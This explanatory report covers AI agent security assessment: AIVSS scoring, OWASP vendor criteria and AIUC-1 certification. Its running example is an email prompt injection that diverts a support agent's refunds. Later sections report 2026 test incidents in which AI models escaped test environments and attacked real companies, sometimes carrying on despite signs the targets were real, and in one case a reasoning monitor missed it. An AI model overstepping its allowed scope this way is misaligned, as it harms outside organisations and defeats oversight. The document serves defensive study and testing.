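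Human approval shouldn't count as a strong mitigation without evidence, because Microsoft's testers got past it more consistently than any other safeguard. The retailer could send the hostile email again and record how often clerks approve the wrong account. If they almost always refuse, the retailer would have a case for 0.67.

The mitigation factor also caps the score, however severe the flaw. A finding with partial mitigation can't score above 8.3, so it can't be rated Critical, and one with strong mitigation can't score above 6.7. Mitigation can even bring the final score below the CVSS score, although OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor.

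The mitigation factor is poorly suited to a complete repair. If the engineers make the refund program check every account, the attack no longer diverts money, but treating the check as a strong mitigation would still leave a Medium finding with a score of 5.7. The retailer should repeat the test, close the finding and keep the old score only as a record.

### How far assessors disagree

AIVSS depends on CVSS scores, which people often disagree about. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each rated a few vulnerabilities of common types, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. Their ratings were particularly inconsistent for attack vector, user interaction and scope, which records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

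Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of these people gave different severity ratings from before, though not necessarily for every vulnerability. So a severity rating can change between two reports even if the system hasn't changed and the same person wrote both.

Wunder and colleagues found that correct ratings depended more on problems with the metrics than on the assessor's work experience or knowledge of the CVSS documents. This is consistent with an earlier study they cite of CVSS version 2, in which 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database.

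Wunder and colleagues tested CVSS 3.1, while AIVSS requires 4.0, so their percentages may not carry over. Version 4.0 replaced the scope metric with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and subsequent systems, which may help. It kept the attack vector and user interaction metrics, and added a third possible answer for user interaction.

OWASP seems to misapply user interaction as well. CERT/CC's *User Interaction*, a page from a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, defines it as participation by a person other than the attacker. In the goal manipulation example, OWASP assigns the highest level of interaction because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the agent, but the attacker doesn't count under CERT/CC's definition. OWASP uses this example to show how much an agent can amplify a minor flaw, yet without user interaction the flaw's CVSS score would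 be higher than 2.1.

The ten factors give assessors more to disagree about. OWASP scored much the same scenarios in both versions of AIVSS, and the factor total rose in all ten scenarios, from an average of about 5.6 to about 7.7. The supply chain example rose from 1.0 to 6.5. OWASP had replaced one factor, goal-driven planning, with natural language and reworded some of the scenarios, but neither change explains a difference this large. Opacity, identity and multi-agent interaction each went from 0 to 1 for essentially the same attack.

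For the support agent, the CVSS score matters more than the factors. An assessor who considers the loss of customers' money a high impact on integrity might give a CVSS score of 8.7 instead of 6.9. With the same factors, the final score would be 9.4, and the finding would be rated Critical.

OWASP responds that users should read the band and ignore the decimals. Small disagreements between assessors then don't matter unless the score is near the edge of a band. If a second assessor thought persistence was irrelevant because the direct attack ends in one session, the score would drop from 8.6 to 8.3, which is still High. But with human approval and partial mitigation, the support agent scores 6.9. If the second assessor gave the refund tool 1 instead of 0.5, the score would rise to 7.0 and the finding would move from Medium to High.

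AIVSS still makes disagreements easier to find than NVIDIA's hazard formula, which produced scores of 6 and 32 for the same finding. Two assessors can compare their scores for each of the ten factors and discuss the ones that differ. The retailer could ask two people to score each serious finding separately and write down a reason for every factor. CVSS users seem to accept a similar compromise. Of those surveyed by Wunder and colleagues, 85% thought CVSS was inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

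### Calculating with ranks

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings but don't measure the distance between them. A step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings. An "average agent risk of 7.4" in a retailer's report to its executives, for example, would be meaningless.

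The warning is about the results, but the inputs have the same problem. The formula counts a "limited" ability as exactly half as dangerous as a full one, and two limited abilities as equal to one full one. Nobody has shown that a memory lasting one session is half as dangerous as a permanent one. The danger could also depend on how abilities combine. The support agent's notes matter much more because the agent can also pay refunds, but the formula only adds the scores for persistence and tools.

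AIVSS may also count some abilities twice. OWASP asks assessors to rate the CVSS impact on subsequent systems according to everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and contacts with other agents. The same tools and contacts then raise the factor total.

CVSS also turns expert judgement into numbers, and it has been useful for years. That is a reasonable defence of using AIVSS scores for a first sorting, but a weaker defence of the claim that an agent's abilities turn a 2.1 into a 7.1. Even a flaw in the support agent with a CVSS score of 0 would get 5.3 from the formula if the factors stayed the same.

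OWASP looked for some confirmation in a December 2025 survey of the project's contributors. The contributors ranked access control violations as the most severe of the ten risks, with critical systems interaction close behind, along with goal and instruction manipulation. Goal and instruction manipulation has the lowest score in OWASP's examples, but the example describes a mild case in which an assistant gives inaccurate answers, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the survey isn't independent support for the formula, because the respondents had worked on the project and were ranking general risks.

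### What a single number leaves out

The score of 8.6 doesn't include the attack success rate. An email that worked in all 40 attempts might score lower than one that worked in 12, because the assessor could reasonably reduce the factor for non-determinism. Setting that factor to 0 would lower the score to 8.3.

The AIVSS score doesn't account for the amount of money at risk. The retailer wants to know whether it can raise the refund limit from $200 to $500, but the tool would still have tight limits and get 0.5, so the score would stay at 8.6.

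It also doesn't account for physical harm. In one of OWASP's examples, false data makes an agent shut down a city's water supply. The CVSS score is 6.9, the same as the assumed score for a misdirected refund. Wunder and colleagues mention earlier criticism that CVSS doesn't consider consequences for human life. AIVSS raises the water supply score to 9.2 because of the agent's abilities, not because people lose their water.

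Version 0.5 dealt with some of this better. It required a code such as (CVSS:9.3/AARS:1.0) next to each score, so readers could see when a severe flaw lay behind a moderate result. It also suggested adjusting the CVSS score to the organisation and reporting supplemental metrics on safety, recovery and how easily an attacker could automate the attack. Version 0.8 reports one number and makes the components optional, although its template for machine-readable reports requires them. The template has no dedicated fields for the 12 in 40 or the refund limit, so the retailer should ask for both along with the completed template.

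OWASP suggests that a committee from security, privacy, compliance and engineering use the scores and its own judgement to classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk. The class determines how much testing the agent needs and whether senior managers must approve its release. OWASP doesn't set a score at which the committee has to block a release, so the retailer would have to set one.

### A decision tree for repairs

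OWASP is developing a decision tree with industry and academic partners. It uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method in which people answer a series of questions to arrive at an action instead of a score. Version 0.8 announces the tree but doesn't include it, and links to a separate draft. OWASP intends the tree to be used with the severity bands, so that a particular organisation can turn a score into a decision.

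A small tree for the retailer might look like this. The questions and the $1,000 threshold are invented:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can an outsider carry out the attack on the live agent? | Go to question 2 | Record it and test again after the next change |
| 2. Does another control reliably stop the payment? | Repair it in the next planned release | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Would the expected loss reach $1,000 before staff stop the payments? | Switch off the refund tool today | Repair it within a week |

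Suppose the payments staff would notice the attack after ten hostile emails. At a 30% success rate, the retailer can expect three wrong refunds by then. With a limit of $200 per refund, the three refunds would cost at most $600, so the engineers would have a week to repair the agent. With a $500 limit, they could cost $1,500, and the retailer would have to switch off the refund tool. Based on the tree, the retailer therefore shouldn't raise the limit until the agent is repaired.

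People can also disagree about the assumptions in a tree, such as the choice of $1,000 or the head of payments' estimate of how quickly the staff would react, which may be too optimistic. But an executive can challenge either assumption without knowing what a threat multiplier is, and the retailer can test the reaction time by sending ten emails to a copy of the agent and waiting for the alarm.

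## How buyers judge an assessment: OWASP's vendor criteria and AIUC-1

Most people who rely on an assessment never see the tests. The retailer's board reads a summary, an insurer reads a certificate, and a shopper may read one sentence on a website. None of them can tell from a clean result whether the support agent withstood the relevant attacks or the testers never tried them.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to testing the security of a bank. Testers who bring lockpicks can check the doors, but the lockpicks may make staff suspicious and spoil the testers' attempts to talk their way in. If the bank is mainly worried about con artists, the test could give it a false sense of security.

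An outside reader can try to judge the tester using OWASP's vendor criteria, or check whether the agent has a certificate such as AIUC-1.

### OWASP's criteria for choosing a tester

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) is a guide for companies that are choosing a red teaming firm or an automated testing tool. OWASP wants to help them recognise vendors who do little more than run jailbreak prompts. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes what the guide expects for simple and advanced systems:

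| | Simple systems | Advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Chatbots, internal assistants, tools that answer from company documents | Agents that use tools, systems built on MCP, groups of agents |
| What testers should try | Long conversations, false personas, attacks through the documents, repeated attempts | Manipulated tool inputs, hostile text in memory, tricking an ordinary user's agent into calling an administrator's tool |
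| What they should measure | Success rate of jailbreaks, how often attacks get past guardrails, invented answers, severity of leaks | Unsafe tool calls, tool errors, how often one agent contaminates another |

The support agent is an advanced system because it pays refunds and keeps notes. A vendor who treated it as a simple system might report how often the model complies with a hostile request, but not how often money reaches the wrong account.

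The German security firm usd considers the two categories too broad. Its *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026) points out that even a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or set off real transactions. The firm also thinks OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and pays too little attention to the websites and other software around the model. It sells tests by human experts, so it has an interest in making these criticisms, but the first is sound. The support agent might count as simple without its refund tool, yet it could still show a customer's order to a stranger.

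OWASP warns buyers about vendors that present stock jailbreaks as original work, promise one-click testing or complete coverage, or test only the model's output. Its good signs include custom tests that discover something new, human checks of serious findings, and reports that explain the consequences for the business.

The guide also warns against scores that a vendor can't explain, which is another reason to ask for the components of an AIVSS score.

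Reproducibility is harder to judge. OWASP expects logs that let engineers replay an attack step by step. For the refund attack, the logs would have to include the agent's notes as they stood when the attack began. Even if engineers can replay the attack, testers still need to attempt it repeatedly.

Vendors also see a lot of sensitive material, so buyers should ask how long a vendor keeps prompts and answers, who can read them, and whether the vendor sends them to an outside model provider.

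All these questions are about how a vendor works, and a good salesperson can answer them even if the vendor isn't good at finding flaws. The retailer could test that ability directly by keeping an unrepaired copy of the support agent and paying each bidder to test it for a day, without mentioning the refund flaw. A competent bidder should think of hiding instructions in an email, and a day is long enough to repeat the attack until it works.

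### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents. The company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification (Fortune, 2025). In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says that once AI companies offer to do the work for their customers, somebody has to take responsibility for it. Orrick helped develop the standard, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says it also contributed, along with MITRE, Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and Cisco.

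AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Some require documents, such as a plan for what to do when the agent fails. Others require tests. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* quotes several that call for third parties to test for harmful or out-of-scope output at least every three months. AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent, unlike the international standard ISO 42001, which certifies how an organisation manages AI in general.

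Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the company's policies and technical safeguards with the standard.
2. AIUC helps the company fill any gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with hostile scenarios.
4. An auditor examines the evidence.

AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman, where Sigman works, became the first accredited auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba has provisional accreditation and lists five other auditors, including BDO and Grant Thornton. BSI also offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

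*AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says that a certificate lasts 12 months and that AIUC has a library of more than 5,000 hostile scenarios. Mindgard cautions that many of these are variations on the same technique. The retailer should care less about the total than about how many scenarios hide instructions in an email to an agent that can make payments.

AIUC has published an example that is very close to the support agent. It appears in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The example is about an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The right-hand column applies its controls to the support agent before the repair:

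| AIUC-1 control | The support agent |
|---|---|
| Tool authorisation and validation (D003.1) | It may use the refund tool, but nothing checks the account |
| Rate or transaction limits (D003.2) | $200 per refund |
| Records of tool calls (D003.3) | The logs show every refund |
| Human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4, supplemental) | None |
| Independent test of tool calls (D004.1) | Depends on which attacks AIUC tries |

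The support agent might pass the audit of these controls. The wrong refund goes through an approved tool and stays below the limit, so the result for D003.1 depends on whether the auditor expects "validation" to include checking the account number. The technical test would be more likely to catch the flaw, but only if it included a similar email.

### What a certificate asserts

AIUC says that certification normally shows conformity with stated criteria, but doesn't guarantee safety or make anyone else accountable for how a company uses an agent. It also says that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a customer has configured the product properly. If another shop bought the certified support agent and raised the refund limit to $5,000, the certificate would be little evidence about the resulting setup.

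In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser points out that the company seeking the certificate chooses the agent and the tools and data it is submitted with. He therefore advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also advises them to look closely at the tests for safety and society, where documents alone can satisfy a requirement.

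A certificate can also go out of date before it expires. AIUC lists changes that should lead a company to reassess an agent, including a new model version, different memory and a higher transaction limit. A company that raised the support agent's limit from $200 to $500 should test the refund tool again, even if the certificate had ten months left.

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) compares the standard with OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications and identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements. These include the identity of agents, ways to contain an agent while it is running, and proof of where its components came from.

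Evidence from an AIUC-1 audit can also support a score in AIVSS, which AIUC co-published. Human approval (D003.4) is relevant to the autonomy factor, limits on the refund tool (D003.2) to the tools factor, and logs of the agent's actions to the opacity factor. The test of tool calls could support a claim that the retailer's defences are strong, which would lower the score for the wrong refund. A certificate alone doesn't justify that claim; AIUC must also have tried the refund attack and failed.

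### Certified companies and insurance

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, is the clearest example of a certified company. According to Mindgard, it was the first company to get the AIUC-1 certificate and the first to buy insurance based on it. Accounts of AIUC-1 often mention Cisco and JPMorgan Chase as contributors to the standard, but that doesn't mean their own agents are certified. Since June 2026, certified companies have been able to show an AIUC-1 mark in the Cloud Security Alliance's public STAR Registry. Only companies already in the registry can do this, so a company without the mark may still be certified.

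TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, says the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements that a model invents). The wrong refund is neither, because the agent obeyed a fraudster. A retailer that wanted similar insurance would need to check whether the policy also covered unauthorised payments.

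AIUC apparently isn't a licensed insurer. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC designs and prices the policies, while a partner such as Beazley issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how few claims there are.

### One finding for three readers

AIUC recommends giving boards, auditors and technical staff different amounts of detail from the same body of evidence. The retailer could write up the refund finding in three ways, starting with a ticket for the engineers:

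| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Hidden text in a customer's email diverts a refund |
| System | Copy of the live agent, with the versions of the model, system prompt and refund program |
| Steps | Restore the notes, send the attached email through the normal mail route, and record the refund call |
| Expected result | The refund goes to the account on the order |
| Actual result | In 12 of 40 attempts, it went to the account in the email |
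| Evidence | Logs of all 40 attempts |
| Severity | AIVSS v0.8: 8.6, High (CVSS 6.9, factors 5.5) |
| Repair | The refund program rejects any account that doesn't match the order |
| Retest | Send five forged requests to the refund program, which must reject all of them, then repeat the 40 emails |

An engineer can reproduce the problem from this and knows when the repair is complete. The ticket doesn't say what an attack would cost, whether to leave the refund tool on in the meantime, or who may decide that. The executive summary does:

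> A fraudster who emails our support agent can divert a customer's refund of up to $200 to the wrong account. The attack worked in 12 of 40 attempts on a copy of the agent. We know of no real cases. Payments staff would probably notice an attack after about ten emails. By then, we could expect to have lost up to $600, or up to $1,500 if the limit were $500. Engineers can repair the flaw within a week. We recommend keeping the $200 limit until the testers confirm the repair.

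The $600 is an expected loss based on an estimate of how quickly staff would react, but an executive could easily mistake it for the worst case. The summary also leaves out the uncertainty in the success rate and the possibility that hostile text in the agent's notes could divert refunds after the emails stop. If the testers didn't examine the notes, the summary should say so.

Once the repair is complete, the retailer could tell its customers:

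> In September, an outside firm tested the security of our support assistant and found a weakness that could have sent a refund to the wrong account. We have repaired it, and the firm has checked the repair. We know of no customer who lost money. If you are missing a refund, please contact us.

The retailer has a good reason to leave out the email, since other shops may have agents with the same flaw, but it has less reason to leave out how long the weakness existed. The claim about lost money is also weaker than it sounds, because a diverted refund looks like any other payment in the logs. The retailer should check that every past refund went to the account on the order before publishing that claim, though customers would still have no way to find out whether it did.

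A statement that the agent "has AIUC-1 certification" would tell customers even less. It could be true both before and after the repair.

### Who pays and who writes the criteria

The retailer pays for its own tests and wants a good result, and the testing firm wants to be hired again. Zeltser sees the same problem with AIUC-1, because companies choose their own auditors. Auditors competing for repeat business may promise a "fast and easy" process. He says such promises have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, a common report on a company's security controls.

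Zeltser is more worried about AIUC's combination of roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also helps companies fill gaps before testing them, so it is partly evaluating its own advice. He compares this to credit rating agencies, whose clients paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost them money. This incentive is real, but Mindgard notes that it is weaker than a traditional insurer's, since AIUC's partner pays the claims and AIUC risks mainly its commission. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a stronger version of the argument, proposing that developers of the most advanced AI be required to buy liability insurance so that insurers risk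 their own capital when they assess a developer. Even then, insurers would care most about losses that lead to claims, and a customer who never notices a missing $40 refund won't file one.

Vendors also help write the criteria buyers use to judge them. ElevenLabs contributed to AIUC-1 and was then the first company to be certified under it. The vendor NeuralTrust contributed to OWASP's manual. Such companies have seen how agents fail, so it would be hard to write useful criteria without them. But they have little reason to add a test that their own products would fail, so buyers should check who contributed.

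AIUC offers other safeguards. A separate firm audits the evidence, and new auditors must complete an audit under observation before they get full accreditation. This provides some independence, but AIUC still sets the terms. For ISO 42001, outside bodies accredit the auditors. AIUC also discloses its commercial interest, says that certificates should never replace a company's own judgement, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence".

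The quarterly tests may be the most useful safeguard, if buyers can see the results. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling a certified agent that fails one, so a valid certificate doesn't show how the agent did in last quarter's test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest. They should also ask which findings are still open and whether the company has changed the agent since.

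## What outside studies and the 2026 test incidents show

In 2024 Feffer and Sinha, with three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, collected public reports of six AI red teaming exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at the hacker conference DEF CON. These systems are now old, and the researchers could study only what companies chose to disclose, so the findings are best read as a record of how the field started.

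Most of the exercises had a broad goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. The organisers hoped this would encourage testers to explore widely, but some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The research papers had a similar problem in defining attackers. Some assumed an attacker could only type prompts, while others assumed the attacker could tamper with a model's training. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaks of private data.

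The teams also differed. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises went on for six or seven months before release. A report that testers "found nothing serious" would mean very different things in these two cases, and readers often couldn't tell which applied. The organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, released the full set of attacks (38,961) in only one, and gave the total cost in none.

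All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The companies proposed or made various repairs, but often gave so little detail that Feffer and Sinha couldn't tell whether the repairs were sufficient. The researchers suspect that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team may recommend it but has no power to block the release. They still don't dismiss red teaming, because in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

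Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began as a way to challenge plans and assumptions, but that AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model and neglect the people and software around it. They want red teaming to start before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and to continue through seven stages until the system is retired. The paper doesn't study a sample of red teams, so it can't show how common the narrow approach is. They concede that cybersecurity methods may not fully transfer to systems that behave probabilistically.

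### How far the frameworks answer the critics

The frameworks of 2025 and 2026 deal with some of these criticisms better than others:

| Criticism | What the frameworks offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vague threat models | Microsoft's format names the attacker, weakness and harm; MAESTRO lists threats layer by layer | The Cloud Security Alliance's testing guide leaves the threat model to its users |
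| Very different teams | NVIDIA suggests who should do each kind of work; OWASP tells buyers what to ask a vendor | A minimum amount of time or number of attempts |
| Uneven reporting | OWASP lists what a finding should contain and wants testers to name the threats they didn't test | Any duty to publish results |
| Repairs that outsiders can't check | OWASP wants a second test and report; Microsoft's RAMPART can repeat an attack after every change | A common severity level at which a release must stop |
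| Too much attention to the model | NVIDIA, Microsoft, OWASP and the Alliance all include the surrounding system | Much on whether the system should exist, apart from Microsoft's Clarity |

The frameworks answer the last criticism best. Microsoft argued for testing whole systems in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), six months before Majumdar and his co-authors published their paper. But testers don't necessarily follow written advice, and OWASP's 2026 warning about vendors who test only a model's output suggests that this narrow approach persists.

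Neither study compares assessments that followed a framework with assessments that didn't, so neither can show whether a framework helps testers find more flaws or gets more of them repaired. The retailer in the example could test this on a small scale. It would plant the same ten flaws in several copies of the support agent, ask half of the testing firms to follow OWASP's manual and let the others work as they liked. It would then count the flaws each firm found and, three months later, how many its engineers had repaired.

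### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies during tests. The tests were meant to measure how well a new frontier model can hack, not to assess a company's product under one of the frameworks. In a typical task, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Unlike the support agent, which is the target of an assessment, the model in such a test is the attacker.

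On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape from an isolated test and had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs, in three incidents, had reached real organisations. All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, an outside security firm.

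Only fictional targets were meant to be in scope. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look.

In one incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

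Meta's case was similar. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta as saying that a configuration error by Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* repeats press reports that the model also changed something inside those systems. Meta promised a full retrospective.

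Google's Gemini reached three real companies after Irregular asked it to find data inside simulated ones, again supposedly without internet access. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one of the real companies shared a fictional one's name and Gemini guessed a password, while in the other two cases it used credentials found in public repositories. Another report says all three shared a name with a fictional company. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information.

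The three developers learned of the breaches and disclosed them in different ways:

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | The earliest known case was in January 2026 | No date in the reports of 5 August | May 2026 |
| How the developer found out | It began checking its own records on 23 July | Irregular told it | Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July |
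| When the affected companies heard | Anthropic contacted the first three on 27 July and could reach two | Irregular says it contacted affected companies during its investigation | Google says it made sure all three knew, but gives no date |
| When the public heard | 30 July, and September for a fourth incident | 5 August, the day of a press report | 18 September, after a press report |

The January case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, went unnoticed for about seven months and came to light only after Anthropic's first search, which had missed a set of transcripts. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already complained about a three-month delay, counting from April. The office also wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The evidence supports this criticism,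 since Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

How common such failures are is less clear. The six runs in the first review amount to about one in 23,500, but developers run these tests many thousands of times. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they didn't establish an industry pattern. The later disclosures are weaker evidence of a pattern than their number suggests, because several developers relied on the same supplier, Irregular, which attributes its customers' cases to the same underlying issue.

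### Did the models know?

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It revised this view in a longer assessment in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being willing to risk harm to finish the task.

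In one experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 at points in the original run and changed the information it received. Stronger hints that it was on the real internet made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

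Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they may behave differently toward a real company.

Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Google didn't publicise its case because Gemini stopped each time it realised that a company was real, which Google took as a sign that its safety measures had worked. Anthropic's research model had also stopped by itself, but when the researchers reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time. Gemini stopped in all three cases, which is encouraging, but similar reruns would better show whether it stops reliably. It had also already entered all three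 companies' systems before it stopped.

### Where the frameworks' rules would have failed

OWASP's rules on permissions and Google's ownership rule both determine in advance which systems testers may attack. Nobody thought these tests needed permission from outsiders, because the targets were fictional. A tester who filled in OWASP's checklist could honestly have written that every target had agreed. The model had even less information, since it couldn't look up who owned a system and its prompt didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

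The more basic failure was that nobody checked the test environment. The Cloud Security Alliance tells testers to set up a protected environment, and a careful scope statement lists what it may connect to, but someone still has to test whether those limits work. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion column, points out that ordinary scoping rules assume the environment behaves as both sides think it does. In this case, trying to open a public website from the test machine might have revealed the problem in a minute. That check wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's July incident, in which the models got out of the test environment on their own.

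A stop condition also works only if a person or program notices when it applies. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A rule such as "stop if anything leaves the test environment" would have made no difference without live monitoring of the network.

The frameworks are weakest on notifying outsiders. OWASP's escalation procedure covers only people within the organisation that ordered the test, and the victims here had no connection with that organisation. The retailer's rules have the same gap, because they don't make anyone responsible for telling a stranger whose account the testers had reached by mistake.

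### What carries over to the support agent

Testing the support agent is much less dangerous than testing whether a frontier model can hack, because nobody tells the agent to attack anything and its model normally has the supplier's safeguards switched on. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use, and says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what happened.

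The risk rises if the retailer's testers use AI agents as attackers, as Google's red team recommends. If an agent has to divert a refund on the test copy but the copy's refund program has crashed, it might look for another refund program and find the live one. Anthropic's research model began looking elsewhere after it couldn't reach its intended target. The retailer should confirm that the task is possible before starting, block the test copy's route to the live payment system, and have a person watch the first runs.

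Even a test run by people could reach an outsider. If the testers invent a customer called Anna Miller and guess an email address for her, that address may belong to a real Anna Miller, who would then receive messages about a refund she never requested. Addresses ending in ".example" avoid this because nobody can register a domain with that ending.

Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat everything as simulated. The retailer should therefore base its stop conditions on network and payment records, not on the agent's account of its actions.

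On contracts, SC Media's column adds that a firm that discovers a configuration error months later should be able to tell each customer whether it affected their tests. This matters even if nothing escaped. If the retailer's testers had accidentally switched off the email filter on the test copy, the 12 successes in 40 attempts would not describe the live agent. The firm can tell customers whether an error affected them only if it records the version and configuration it used in every run.

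### What the companies changed

Anthropic has described its changes in the most detail. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it added safeguards. A new classifier looks for signs that a model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If it finds any, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In later checks, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents, though Anthropic ran those checks itself.

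Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The test runs in isolation, with no outside connection except to the model, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to break out under close supervision, without internet access, and has to stop and report if it succeeds.
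- Testers confirm that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
- A monitor that knows the scope watches each run, alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes outside it.

The prompt should also give instructions instead of describing the environment. If somebody has left the connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated, whereas "You should not access the internet" still applies. A retailer that uses AI attackers could copy this rule at no cost, but it would still need the network controls because a model may ignore an instruction.

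Isolation isn't suitable for every test. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test where the institute had deliberately given it access. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic now wants to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

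Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff so that it can investigate Anthropic's four incidents. METR has at least eight weeks for the investigation, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

The other companies have said less. Google says Irregular has changed its testing processes but doesn't explain how. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular says it fixed all known issues weeks before Google confirmed its case. SC Media's column mentions work on documenting how environments are set up, rechecking them and sharing forensic evidence. Irregular has also promised a white paper on running such tests safely.

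### The US government's practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes several that match that summer's failures. The agencies recommend that organisations allow an agent to contact only listed addresses, through a monitored gateway. They also recommend planting decoys that reveal when an agent has exceeded its limits, and having a policy for shutting it down, including when the monitoring fails. Before restarting, organisations should check that the logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism work.

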